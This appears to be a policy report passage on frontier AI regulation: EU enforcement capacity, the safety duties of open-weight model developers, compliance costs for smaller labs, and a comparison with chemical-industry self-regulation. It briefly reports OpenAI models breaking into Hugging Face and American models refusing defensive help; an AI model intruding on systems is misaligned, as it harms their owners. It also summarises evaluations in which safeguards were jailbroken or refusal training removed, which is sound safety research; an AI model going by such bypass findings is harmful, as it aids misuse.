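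The AI Office's ability to do that is less certain. Before its enforcement powers began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is about four people for each of the ten or so companies that later received safety questions, which release new models every few months. Outside experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency can help, but the office still relies heavily on what companies tell it.

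An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also argues that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Its signatories, who include several civil society groups and Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Checking claims about computing power is especially important because a company that understated how much it used could avoid the heavier duties altogether unless the Commission noticed.

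### How far a legal duty evens out treatment

The Act covers developers more evenly than anything the United States has adopted. OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and DeepSeek has never signed, but the same duty applies to each of them if it supplies a model with systemic risk in the EU. A developer can't reduce its obligations by declining to sign or by publishing its model's weights.

The standard is less even, because signatories choose their own risk levels and non-signatories choose their own methods as well. The AI Office could narrow these differences by comparing companies' assessments and rejecting the weakest, but it would need to publish enough of its reasoning for other companies to learn what passes. More directly, the Act allows the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act that gives it "general validity within the Union". This could extend the safety chapter to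 companies that refused to sign it, though each would still set its own risk levels unless the Commission tightened the text first.

Politics may affect enforcement too. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, and the first two AI cases would both be against American firms. The Commission could respond to accusations of bias by asking European and Chinese developers with comparable models the same questions and publishing them. If it went easier on American companies to avoid a trade dispute, companies would still have the same legal duties, but their risk of punishment would depend on which government backed them.

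## Developers that release model weights

The EU's AI Act gives the developer of a highly capable open-weight model the same duties as a closed competitor. These duties are harder for the open-weight developer to carry out, because most company safety frameworks are written for models that the developer still controls after release. Once the weights are public, the developer can carry out some duties as well as before, but others only on its own service or not at all.

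### A framework, duty by duty

The table shows what each duty in a typical framework does for copies of the model that other people run.

| Duty | Effect on other people's copies |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Full, if testers also try modified versions |
| Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Lasting, but incomplete |
| Delay or cancel the release | Full, but only until release |
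| Protect the weights from theft | None after release |
| Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Weak, because users can undo it |
| Screen requests and answers with classifiers | None, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Monitor users, ban accounts and vet trusted customers | None, unless whoever runs the copy does so |
| Fix weaknesses found later | Only for people who switch to the new version |
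| Withdraw the model | None |
| Report incidents | Only incidents the developer hears about |

Developers of open models can also use safety testing, but they need to find out what a skilled person could turn the model into, whereas developers of closed models need to find out what people can do with the model while its safeguards are running. Tests of an open model should therefore include versions that no longer refuse requests and versions that the testers have retrained for harmful work. Filtering the training data also works for open models, because knowledge kept out of the model this way is missing no matter who runs it, though a new owner may be able to train it back in.

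The decision to release matters far more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Anthropic could release Fable 5, learn of a weakness and add a classifier three weeks later, but an open-weight developer can't take back its first version. It can still release in stages by offering the model on its own service before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested the model during that gap and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Security against theft matters during such a gap because a thief could publish the weights early, but it serves no purpose once the developer has published them.

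People who download a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily, as AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Classifiers, monitoring, account bans and customer vetting protect only the service that uses them. Companies that host open models for paying customers could add these measures if a law or licence required it. That would cover many users of the largest models, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has 753 billion parameters and needs far more computing power than a home computer has. But a group with its own servers would avoid these measures. The research institute Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

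A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but attackers can keep the old one. The developer has no realistic way to recall a popular model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. The European Commission could order Z.ai to stop distributing the model in the EU, but that wouldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

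Reporting duties still apply to developers that release model weights, but they are less effective. The developer of a closed model can find misuse in its own records, whereas an open-weight developer may first learn of it from the news. California's time limit for reporting an incident runs from when the developer discovers it, so two developers could obey the same rule and report very different shares of the harm their models cause.

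### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Filtering training data is attractive because it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model instead of training the model to withhold it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without material relevant to biological weapons. The models kept their other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, much more than ordinary safety training withstood.

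The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filter. The models were also small, and the result may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

Filtering will probably do less against cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing software. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains over that model came from later training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately trained the model to discover vulnerabilities, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended. A developer can't easily filter out an ability that emerges from training on legitimate tasks.

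Developers can also test for the worst case before release. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes the method. OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious owner might. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" threshold in the company's framework. It was slightly better at biology than other open models, but didn't substantially advance what was already available.

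This is the closest open-weight equivalent to the tests in a closed developer's framework, and any developer with the money to train a frontier model could run it. Its main weakness is that attackers keep improving their methods after the weights are released, so a reassuring result may be wrong within months. A developer should therefore leave a margin below the threshold.

Z.ai has published much less. It reported no results for GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The GLM-5.3 model card lists three cyber benchmarks, which measure the model's capabilities, but no safeguard tests or worst-case test of a modified version.

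### How far open models trail closed ones

A rule that covers only closed models limits access to a dangerous ability only until an open model catches up. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, open models lagged closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

AISI found a longer but shrinking lag for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it reported results on 70 tasks, from novice to expert level, and in simulated company networks. On the tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In the networks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. It also found the newer open models cheaper to run. A long attack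 on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable closed models.

Other estimates mostly fall in the same range. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 overall with a closed model six months older, and put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October, whereas NIST, CAISI's parent body, estimated about four, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Because the estimates vary, a policy that depended on an exact figure would be fragile.

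A delay of a few months can still be useful. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could use it first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived that August and produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had about four months to find flaws, and less time to fix those they found last.

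### What evaluators found

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese open models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance and security. That November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of release.

CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 examines the safeguards in more detail and calls them mixed. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. However, none of the public attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it when it worked as an agent, and it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models.

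CAISI ran these tests on a copy of the model with its refusal training intact, so it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks either. The model was less capable than the leading closed models, though. It achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, in none of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it could attack small, poorly defended networks if someone gave it a way in.

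The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but Irregular's results also suggest that the model's safeguards are weak.

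Outsiders can test open models more easily than closed ones. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without needing anything from Z.ai. To measure a closed model's full ability, CAISI needs the developer to provide a version with the outer safeguards switched off. But outsiders can test an open model this way only after its weights are public, when it is too late to stop the release.

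### What Chinese developers have promised

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI, but had not published a framework by June 2026. In December 2024 it joined Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in signing a separate set of AI Safety Commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The 17 original signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about their safety work. Neither set of commitments includes a penalty for breaking it.

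In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed Chinese framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross, and covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It resembles the American companies' frameworks, but no developer has to adopt it.

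Chinese law is binding but focuses on other problems. The main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Providers must also keep illegal content, including political content, out of their models' answers. These rules are poorly suited to a developer that publishes weights for users abroad to run.

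Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 than any of this clearly required. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it gave selected security partners controlled access and worked on its safeguards. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai conceded that it couldn't control what people did with the model once it released the weights.

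Z.ai therefore used the one safeguard that works fully on an open model, but only for two weeks. The later results suggest that its safety work left the model easy to misuse. Moonshot's gap was shorter, and TechInformed reported that the company published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. A licence can restrict companies that want to stay within the law, but it won't stop someone planning a crime.

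Foreign laws may fail to cover these developers for reasons unrelated to open weights. Investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, but CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million. Even if revenue doubles again this year, it will be well below the $500 million at which the main duties in California, New York and Illinois begin. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of the American states'. Newer models may have used more, but a rule based on compute alone would not have covered any of these three.

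### American companies that publish weights

American developers have usually kept their best models closed and released the weights of weaker ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 in the same week of August 2025, and the open model scored about nine points lower on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the average gap between the best open and closed models in 2026. Google has done something similar with its Gemma models. This approach lets a company support open research without giving away its models' most dangerous abilities, but only while it is willing to let its open models trail the best open models.

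Meta used to be the main exception because it published the weights of its Llama models. In its original framework, from February 2025, it promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level until safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate". This rule suits an open-weight developer because it applies before release. But Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API, so the framework no longer has to cover an open release of Meta's flagship model.

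Nvidia is a better test of whether American commitments work for open weights. It has published a framework and signed the White House Accord, but it has not signed the EU code. Under the Accord, an external auditor could check whether Nvidia tested a model properly before publishing it. The Accord does not specify what safeguards a model needs before its weights become public, or what a company should do when someone removes those safeguards.

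### The case against an exemption

Critics of open release argue that safety rules do little if a developer can avoid them by publishing its model's weights, as it can under the federal testing scheme. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such cyber skills would probably accelerate threats significantly. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

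Exempting open models from testing also distorts competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that many of the best open models are Chinese. Testing only closed models therefore imposes more requirements on American developers than on their Chinese rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thought it could help Chinese companies.

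Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used that code to identify the flaws and build working one-click exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox could reduce this danger by shipping fixes sooner, but every other project that publishes fixes early would have to do the same.

### The case for treating open models differently

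Supporters of open release reply that equal duties would amount to a ban, since developers can't monitor every user or withdraw a model after publishing its weights. That is a good objection to copying a closed developer's framework into law, but a weaker one to the EU's approach, which requires developers to reduce the risk by a method they choose. An open model with modest abilities could meet that duty easily, but a highly capable one might not. The law would then stop its release because of the danger, as it should for a closed model whose safeguards didn't work.

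The loss to defenders is more serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models had refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Closed developers could meet some of this need by approving defenders in advance for versions with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. But a victim that hadn't registered would have to wait for approval during an attack. Open models have other benefits that such programmes can't easily match. AISI notes that users can run them privately and that the provider can't change or retire them. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

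The remaining objection is that American rules would weaken American open-weight models without restricting foreign ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the federal testing framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models. The administration has considered other tools, including liability for American companies that host Chinese models. More recently, it discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service agent. A disclosure rule would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it.

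The US government has some influence before and after a foreign developer releases a model, but very little over the weights themselves. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, including the computing power needed for training. In November the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, partly to make it harder for Chinese companies to train their best models (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). This restriction may slow every Chinese developer, including those that release models safely, so it is a poor substitute for a safety standard.

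American developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting it if they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. This would give users an alternative to Chinese weights. Developers that didn't want the protection could still release whatever they liked.

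### Judging the added risk at release

A compromise is to judge a release by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), an influential paper, argued for measuring this "marginal risk" by comparing open models with existing tools such as closed models and web search. This approach would allow the release of most open models, and developers would make the decision before release, while they still have full control.

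Z.ai reported that its new model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. The leading closed models scored above 76%. Z.ai's figure for Kimi K3 matches the one in the British and American assessment, which makes its testing more credible. Kimi K3 is the fairer baseline for GLM-5.3 because its weights were already due for release, whereas the closed models have safeguards of a kind that users can remove from a model once they have its weights. GLM-5.3 seems to add no capability beyond the best closed models, but it was a large step up from Kimi K3, so it should have faced a much longer delay or a stronger test.

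The baseline can still rise gradually, as it does on the industry's jailbreak scales. Suppose four developers had released models that scored 38%, 43%, 49% and 54%, instead of one model making the whole jump. None would have added more than six points to the previous score, so each developer could have called its contribution small, but attackers would have ended up with the same ability as after the single jump. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline for a year at a time and setting an absolute level above which no one may publish weights without proof that the safeguards will last.

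A developer might also argue that someone else will soon release an equally capable model. If a rival's release were two months away, holding back GLM-5.3 would delay the danger by only two months. The lag estimates make this plausible, but the delay would still matter because defenders could use those months to fix software. The argument is also weaker if the rival has to pass the same test.

An outside evaluator would need time to run that test. Seven days were enough for AISI and CAISI to publish a preliminary result on Kimi K3, though the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. The two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was too short for CAISI, which published its assessment on 17 September, nearly three weeks after Z.ai was due to publish the weights.

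## Smaller developers

Most safety rules for frontier models began as practices that the largest AI companies developed for themselves. Smaller developers have less money for testers, auditors and security staff, and some suspect that their larger rivals expect to benefit from this.

Developers smaller than the leading companies can still be large. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses and governments, expects to have more than 1,000 employees once it combines with the German developer Aleph Alpha. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* cites a valuation of around $20 billion for the combined company and €21 billion for Mistral.

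### What the smaller labs want

The White House briefed only a handful of companies on its framework for testing new models, and it left out open-weight models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source labs feared the result would favour closed, "government-approved" models. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model or what submitting one would mean.

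The exemption could also help these companies by sparing them a review that their larger rivals may face. Which effect is stronger depends on customers. A bank might treat a federal review as a mark of quality, even though the review covers only cyber abilities and officials have no formal power to approve models.

Publishing the rules and letting any developer volunteer a model would resolve most of these complaints. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants to put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

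Cohere's main concern is who writes the rules. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, permanent external evaluators inside AI companies, and a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety.

Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he compares Amodei's plan with the American system for rating bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies but, by his account, did not publish how others could qualify. The agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities.

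Gomez's warning is relevant to AI auditing. Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor, and the White House Accord doesn't define who counts as independent. California's SB 813 avoids one of the mistakes Gomez describes by requiring the state to publish its criteria for recognising auditors. To partly address another, Anthropic favours assigning assessors at random so that a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient one, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

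Gomez wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, as part of a global effort (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommended that the G7 governments accept AI executives' offer to set standards jointly with them, if governments and civil society had a place in the process and the results were enforceable.

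Cohere has commercial reasons for its position. It sells models that run inside a customer's own systems, and Gomez says it cannot see the data passing through them or shut them off, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*. A duty to monitor users or withdraw a model would therefore be nearly as hard for Cohere to meet as for an open-weight developer, although Cohere at least knows its customers and could put conditions in their contracts.

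The companies don't divide neatly by size over open-weight models either. In July, Cohere signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting such models. Many of the largest AI companies also signed, but Anthropic didn't, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026).

### What compliance costs

No independent study of what frontier safety rules cost developers appears to be public. The largest known figure is in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years so that outside evaluators can work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.

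That is $200 million a year for each company, but it is a poor estimate of compliance costs. The commitment is voluntary, the announcement gives no breakdown, and Accenture can use its new capacity to serve other developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes the deal as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, though the announcement does not include that claim. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic does pay Accenture directly for its work for now, but wants government or pooled funding to take over in the long term.

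Some tests are far cheaper to run. FAR.AI and AISI reported that some of their attacks cost under $300. This excludes researchers' salaries and the work of building the tests, which probably cost much more than the computing. Trials with human participants and protection against skilled thieves are likely to cost even more.

An example shows why smaller companies worry about fixed costs. A developer that needs 20 specialists at $300,000 each, $3 million for outside testing and computing, and $1 million for an auditor would spend $10 million a year. The table compares this cost with four levels of revenue and includes Anthropic's $200 million a year as an extreme case.

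| Developer | Yearly revenue | Share taken by $10 million (assumed cost) | Share taken by $200 million (extreme case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $50 billion (assumed) | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Developer at the states' revenue threshold | $500 million | 2% | 40% |
| Z.ai | $105 million (CAISI's figure for 2025) | 9.5% | 190% |
| Start-up | $10 million (assumed) | 100% | 2,000% |

The developer at the states' threshold pays 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. The real difference would be smaller, because a large developer has more models to test and more systems to audit, and a developer with one model might need fewer specialists. But even $3 million would be nearly 3% of Z.ai's revenue.

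Some of these companies can also pay more than their revenue suggests. BetaKit cites a report that Cohere was close to raising between $2 billion and $3 billion, and $10 million is at most 0.5% of that. A developer that can afford a frontier training run can usually afford to test the result. A university or start-up that retrains someone else's model is much less likely to be able to afford testing.

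### How the laws spare small firms

Lawmakers can ease the burden on smaller firms with a compute threshold, a revenue threshold or simpler duties. California uses all three, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The EU has no revenue threshold, so a start-up with almost no income could face its heavier duties.

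These thresholds let a small developer easily find out whether a law applies to it. But they work well only if small developers build less dangerous models, which isn't always true. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below the states' threshold, yet its GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building working exploits.

A small developer can catch up by distilling a stronger model or by using better training methods that need less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous ability first requires 2 × 10^26 operations, and better methods cut that by two-thirds every year. After one year, training a model with that ability would take about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American states' threshold. After three years it would take about 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold too. The first developer would have had to assess and report the danger, but a later one might have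 no such duty unless a regulator stepped in. The later developer might also have fewer people looking for dangers in its model.

Cohere's own account of the technology supports this concern. In a 2025 submission to the White House, the company argued that efficient methods could improve performance and cut costs, that different developers' models were converging in performance, and that more computation alone wouldn't ensure dominance. Its co-founder Nick Frosst says Cohere has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors. If Cohere is right, a compute threshold is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and small developers have a weaker case for a blanket exemption.

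### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler developed an influential version of this idea in 1971, and the FTC (2025) cited it in remarks at a competition forum in Seoul.

The case against the leading AI companies is strongest when it concerns companies about to become serious rivals. If a law required safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees, leading companies that already have them would pay little extra, while a challenger would have to set them up just as it began to threaten the leaders. Evaluators who learned their methods at the leading companies might then judge everyone else by those companies' practices. If the leaders also had an antitrust waiver, they could agree on how fast to develop new models while their competitors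 struggled with the rules.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that Amodei asks for audits, whose cost is fixed, but doesn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. This criticism of his essay is fair, but liability alone wouldn't solve the problem of small developers with dangerous models. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't pay for $5 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harm on that scale.

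FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as quoted in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. AI Central reports that he has called the labs' safety campaign a moat strategy, meaning a way to keep competitors out, but doesn't quote him using the word "moat".

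In August, Ferguson had said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, which he considered a good sign for competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. The two remarks are compatible, because if training becomes cheap enough, costly regulation could become one of the leaders' main protections.

Defenders of the proposed rules can reply that the thresholds exempt nearly all small firms, which is true of the state laws. The $10 million start-up in the table would not have to pay for audits or frameworks, and neither would Z.ai, based on its 2025 revenue. Even the EU's lower compute threshold exempts several Chinese open-weight models, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Cohere's models are probably below the thresholds too if its computation is as modest as its spending, but it doesn't publish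 enough about its training for outsiders to be sure.

The laws passed so far impose no duties on start-ups below their thresholds. Townhall warns that under a federal approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not", but this would make sense only if Congress required every developer to win approval.

The thresholds help growing companies less. A developer whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million could owe the full $10 million in the example. Lawmakers could ease this increase by phasing in the paperwork over two or three years, without delaying safety tests for a dangerous model.

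An exempt company may also face demands from its customers. In *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. If large customers insisted on an outside audit, a small supplier might have to pay for one even though no law required it. Tam also notes that bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits and tests before release. None has passed, and their effect on smaller companies would depend on where Congress set the thresholds.

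The largest companies disagree about how AI should be regulated and don't behave much like a cartel with an agreed plan. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic wants an agency with the power to block dangerous models, Google would have developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body, and Meta rejects the idea of review before release. Still, each company can seek rules that favour it without coordinating with the others, and smaller firms have good reason to want a say in drafting those rules.

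The antitrust waiver is the easiest part of Amodei's proposal to give up. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing law allows companies to coordinate to prevent catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver. Dropping it would remove much of the reason for suspicion without weakening the case for testing dangerous models.

### Shared testing and duties based on capability

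A law could require a short standard test of every new model above a low compute threshold, regardless of the developer's size. If the model showed little dangerous ability, its developer would file the result and have almost nothing more to do. If the model crossed a capability threshold, even a developer with 50 employees would need to ensure full testing and adequate safeguards.

A small developer shouldn't have to run the first test alone. It might lack the skills to find everything its model can do, and it would have an incentive not to look very hard. A public testing service could apply the same methods to everyone. CAISI and AISI already test open-weight models from Chinese developers, and the federal framework lets participating developers ask whether a model is covered. The government could extend that service to smaller and open-weight developers for free.

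Pielemeier and colleagues report that OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's central testing body. A levy on revenue could fund the tests. At 0.02%, the large developer in the table would pay $10 million a year and Z.ai would pay $21,000. Large companies might object to subsidising their rivals' tests, but they would benefit if fewer dangerous models reached the market without safeguards. To avoid the problem Gomez sees in the rating agencies, a public body would have to collect the levy and choose the testers.

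Even with shared testing, a small developer of a dangerous closed model would have to pay for incident-response staff and strong protection for its weights. It could rent secure computing from a cloud provider, although three of the largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell their own AI models.

Delays could hurt small companies more than fees would. A large developer can sell its existing models while officials examine a new one, but a start-up may have only one product. The testing service would need a fixed deadline for the short test, perhaps two weeks. After that, a developer could go ahead unless officials had found signs of a dangerous ability.

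## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

American nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers each set up a programme to regulate themselves after a disaster at one company damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The chemical programme, Responsible Care, at first let members assess themselves, and researchers found that its members compared badly with other firms on pollution. The nuclear programme sends in inspectors from other companies and has a much better reputation, although the evidence for it is harder to test.

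### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry figures showing that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The public did not distinguish between companies, except for people living near a plant.

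All members of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of work companies had to do but not how much pollution they had to cut. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in principle have met by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

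California's SB 53 also sets no minimum level of safety, but the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Responsible Care had no comparable penalty.

### Who joined, and what happened to their pollution

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses several ways a voluntary programme can fail, drawing partly on a 2003 comparison of four trade associations' programmes by Lenox and Jennifer Nash. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection). Members may adopt the rules on paper but skip the costly work (moral hazard). A company may also benefit from the industry's better image while leaving the effort to others (free riding).

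King and Lenox looked for these problems in the reports on toxic chemical releases that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much each facility would normally emit given its size and part of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

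Firms that emitted more than expected, and firms in more polluting parts of the industry, were more likely to belong to the programme in 1990. They may have wanted membership to deflect criticism. Large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals also joined more often, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox found little sign that this mix changed later, so dirty firms don't seem to have rushed to join after the programme started.

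Members also improved more slowly. Each year their emissions scores fell by 0.045 less than those of comparable non-members, about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. In a second comparison, which used total emissions before and after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two.

These results are weaker evidence of harm than they may seem. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in emissions scores was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the programme might have contributed by drawing public attention to firms that stayed out.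 But King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made a company improve faster.

### A better comparison of similar plants

Companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from those that do not in ways that do not appear in emissions data. For example, a firm might join because it is already struggling to reduce pollution, and its slow progress would make the programme look less effective than it is.

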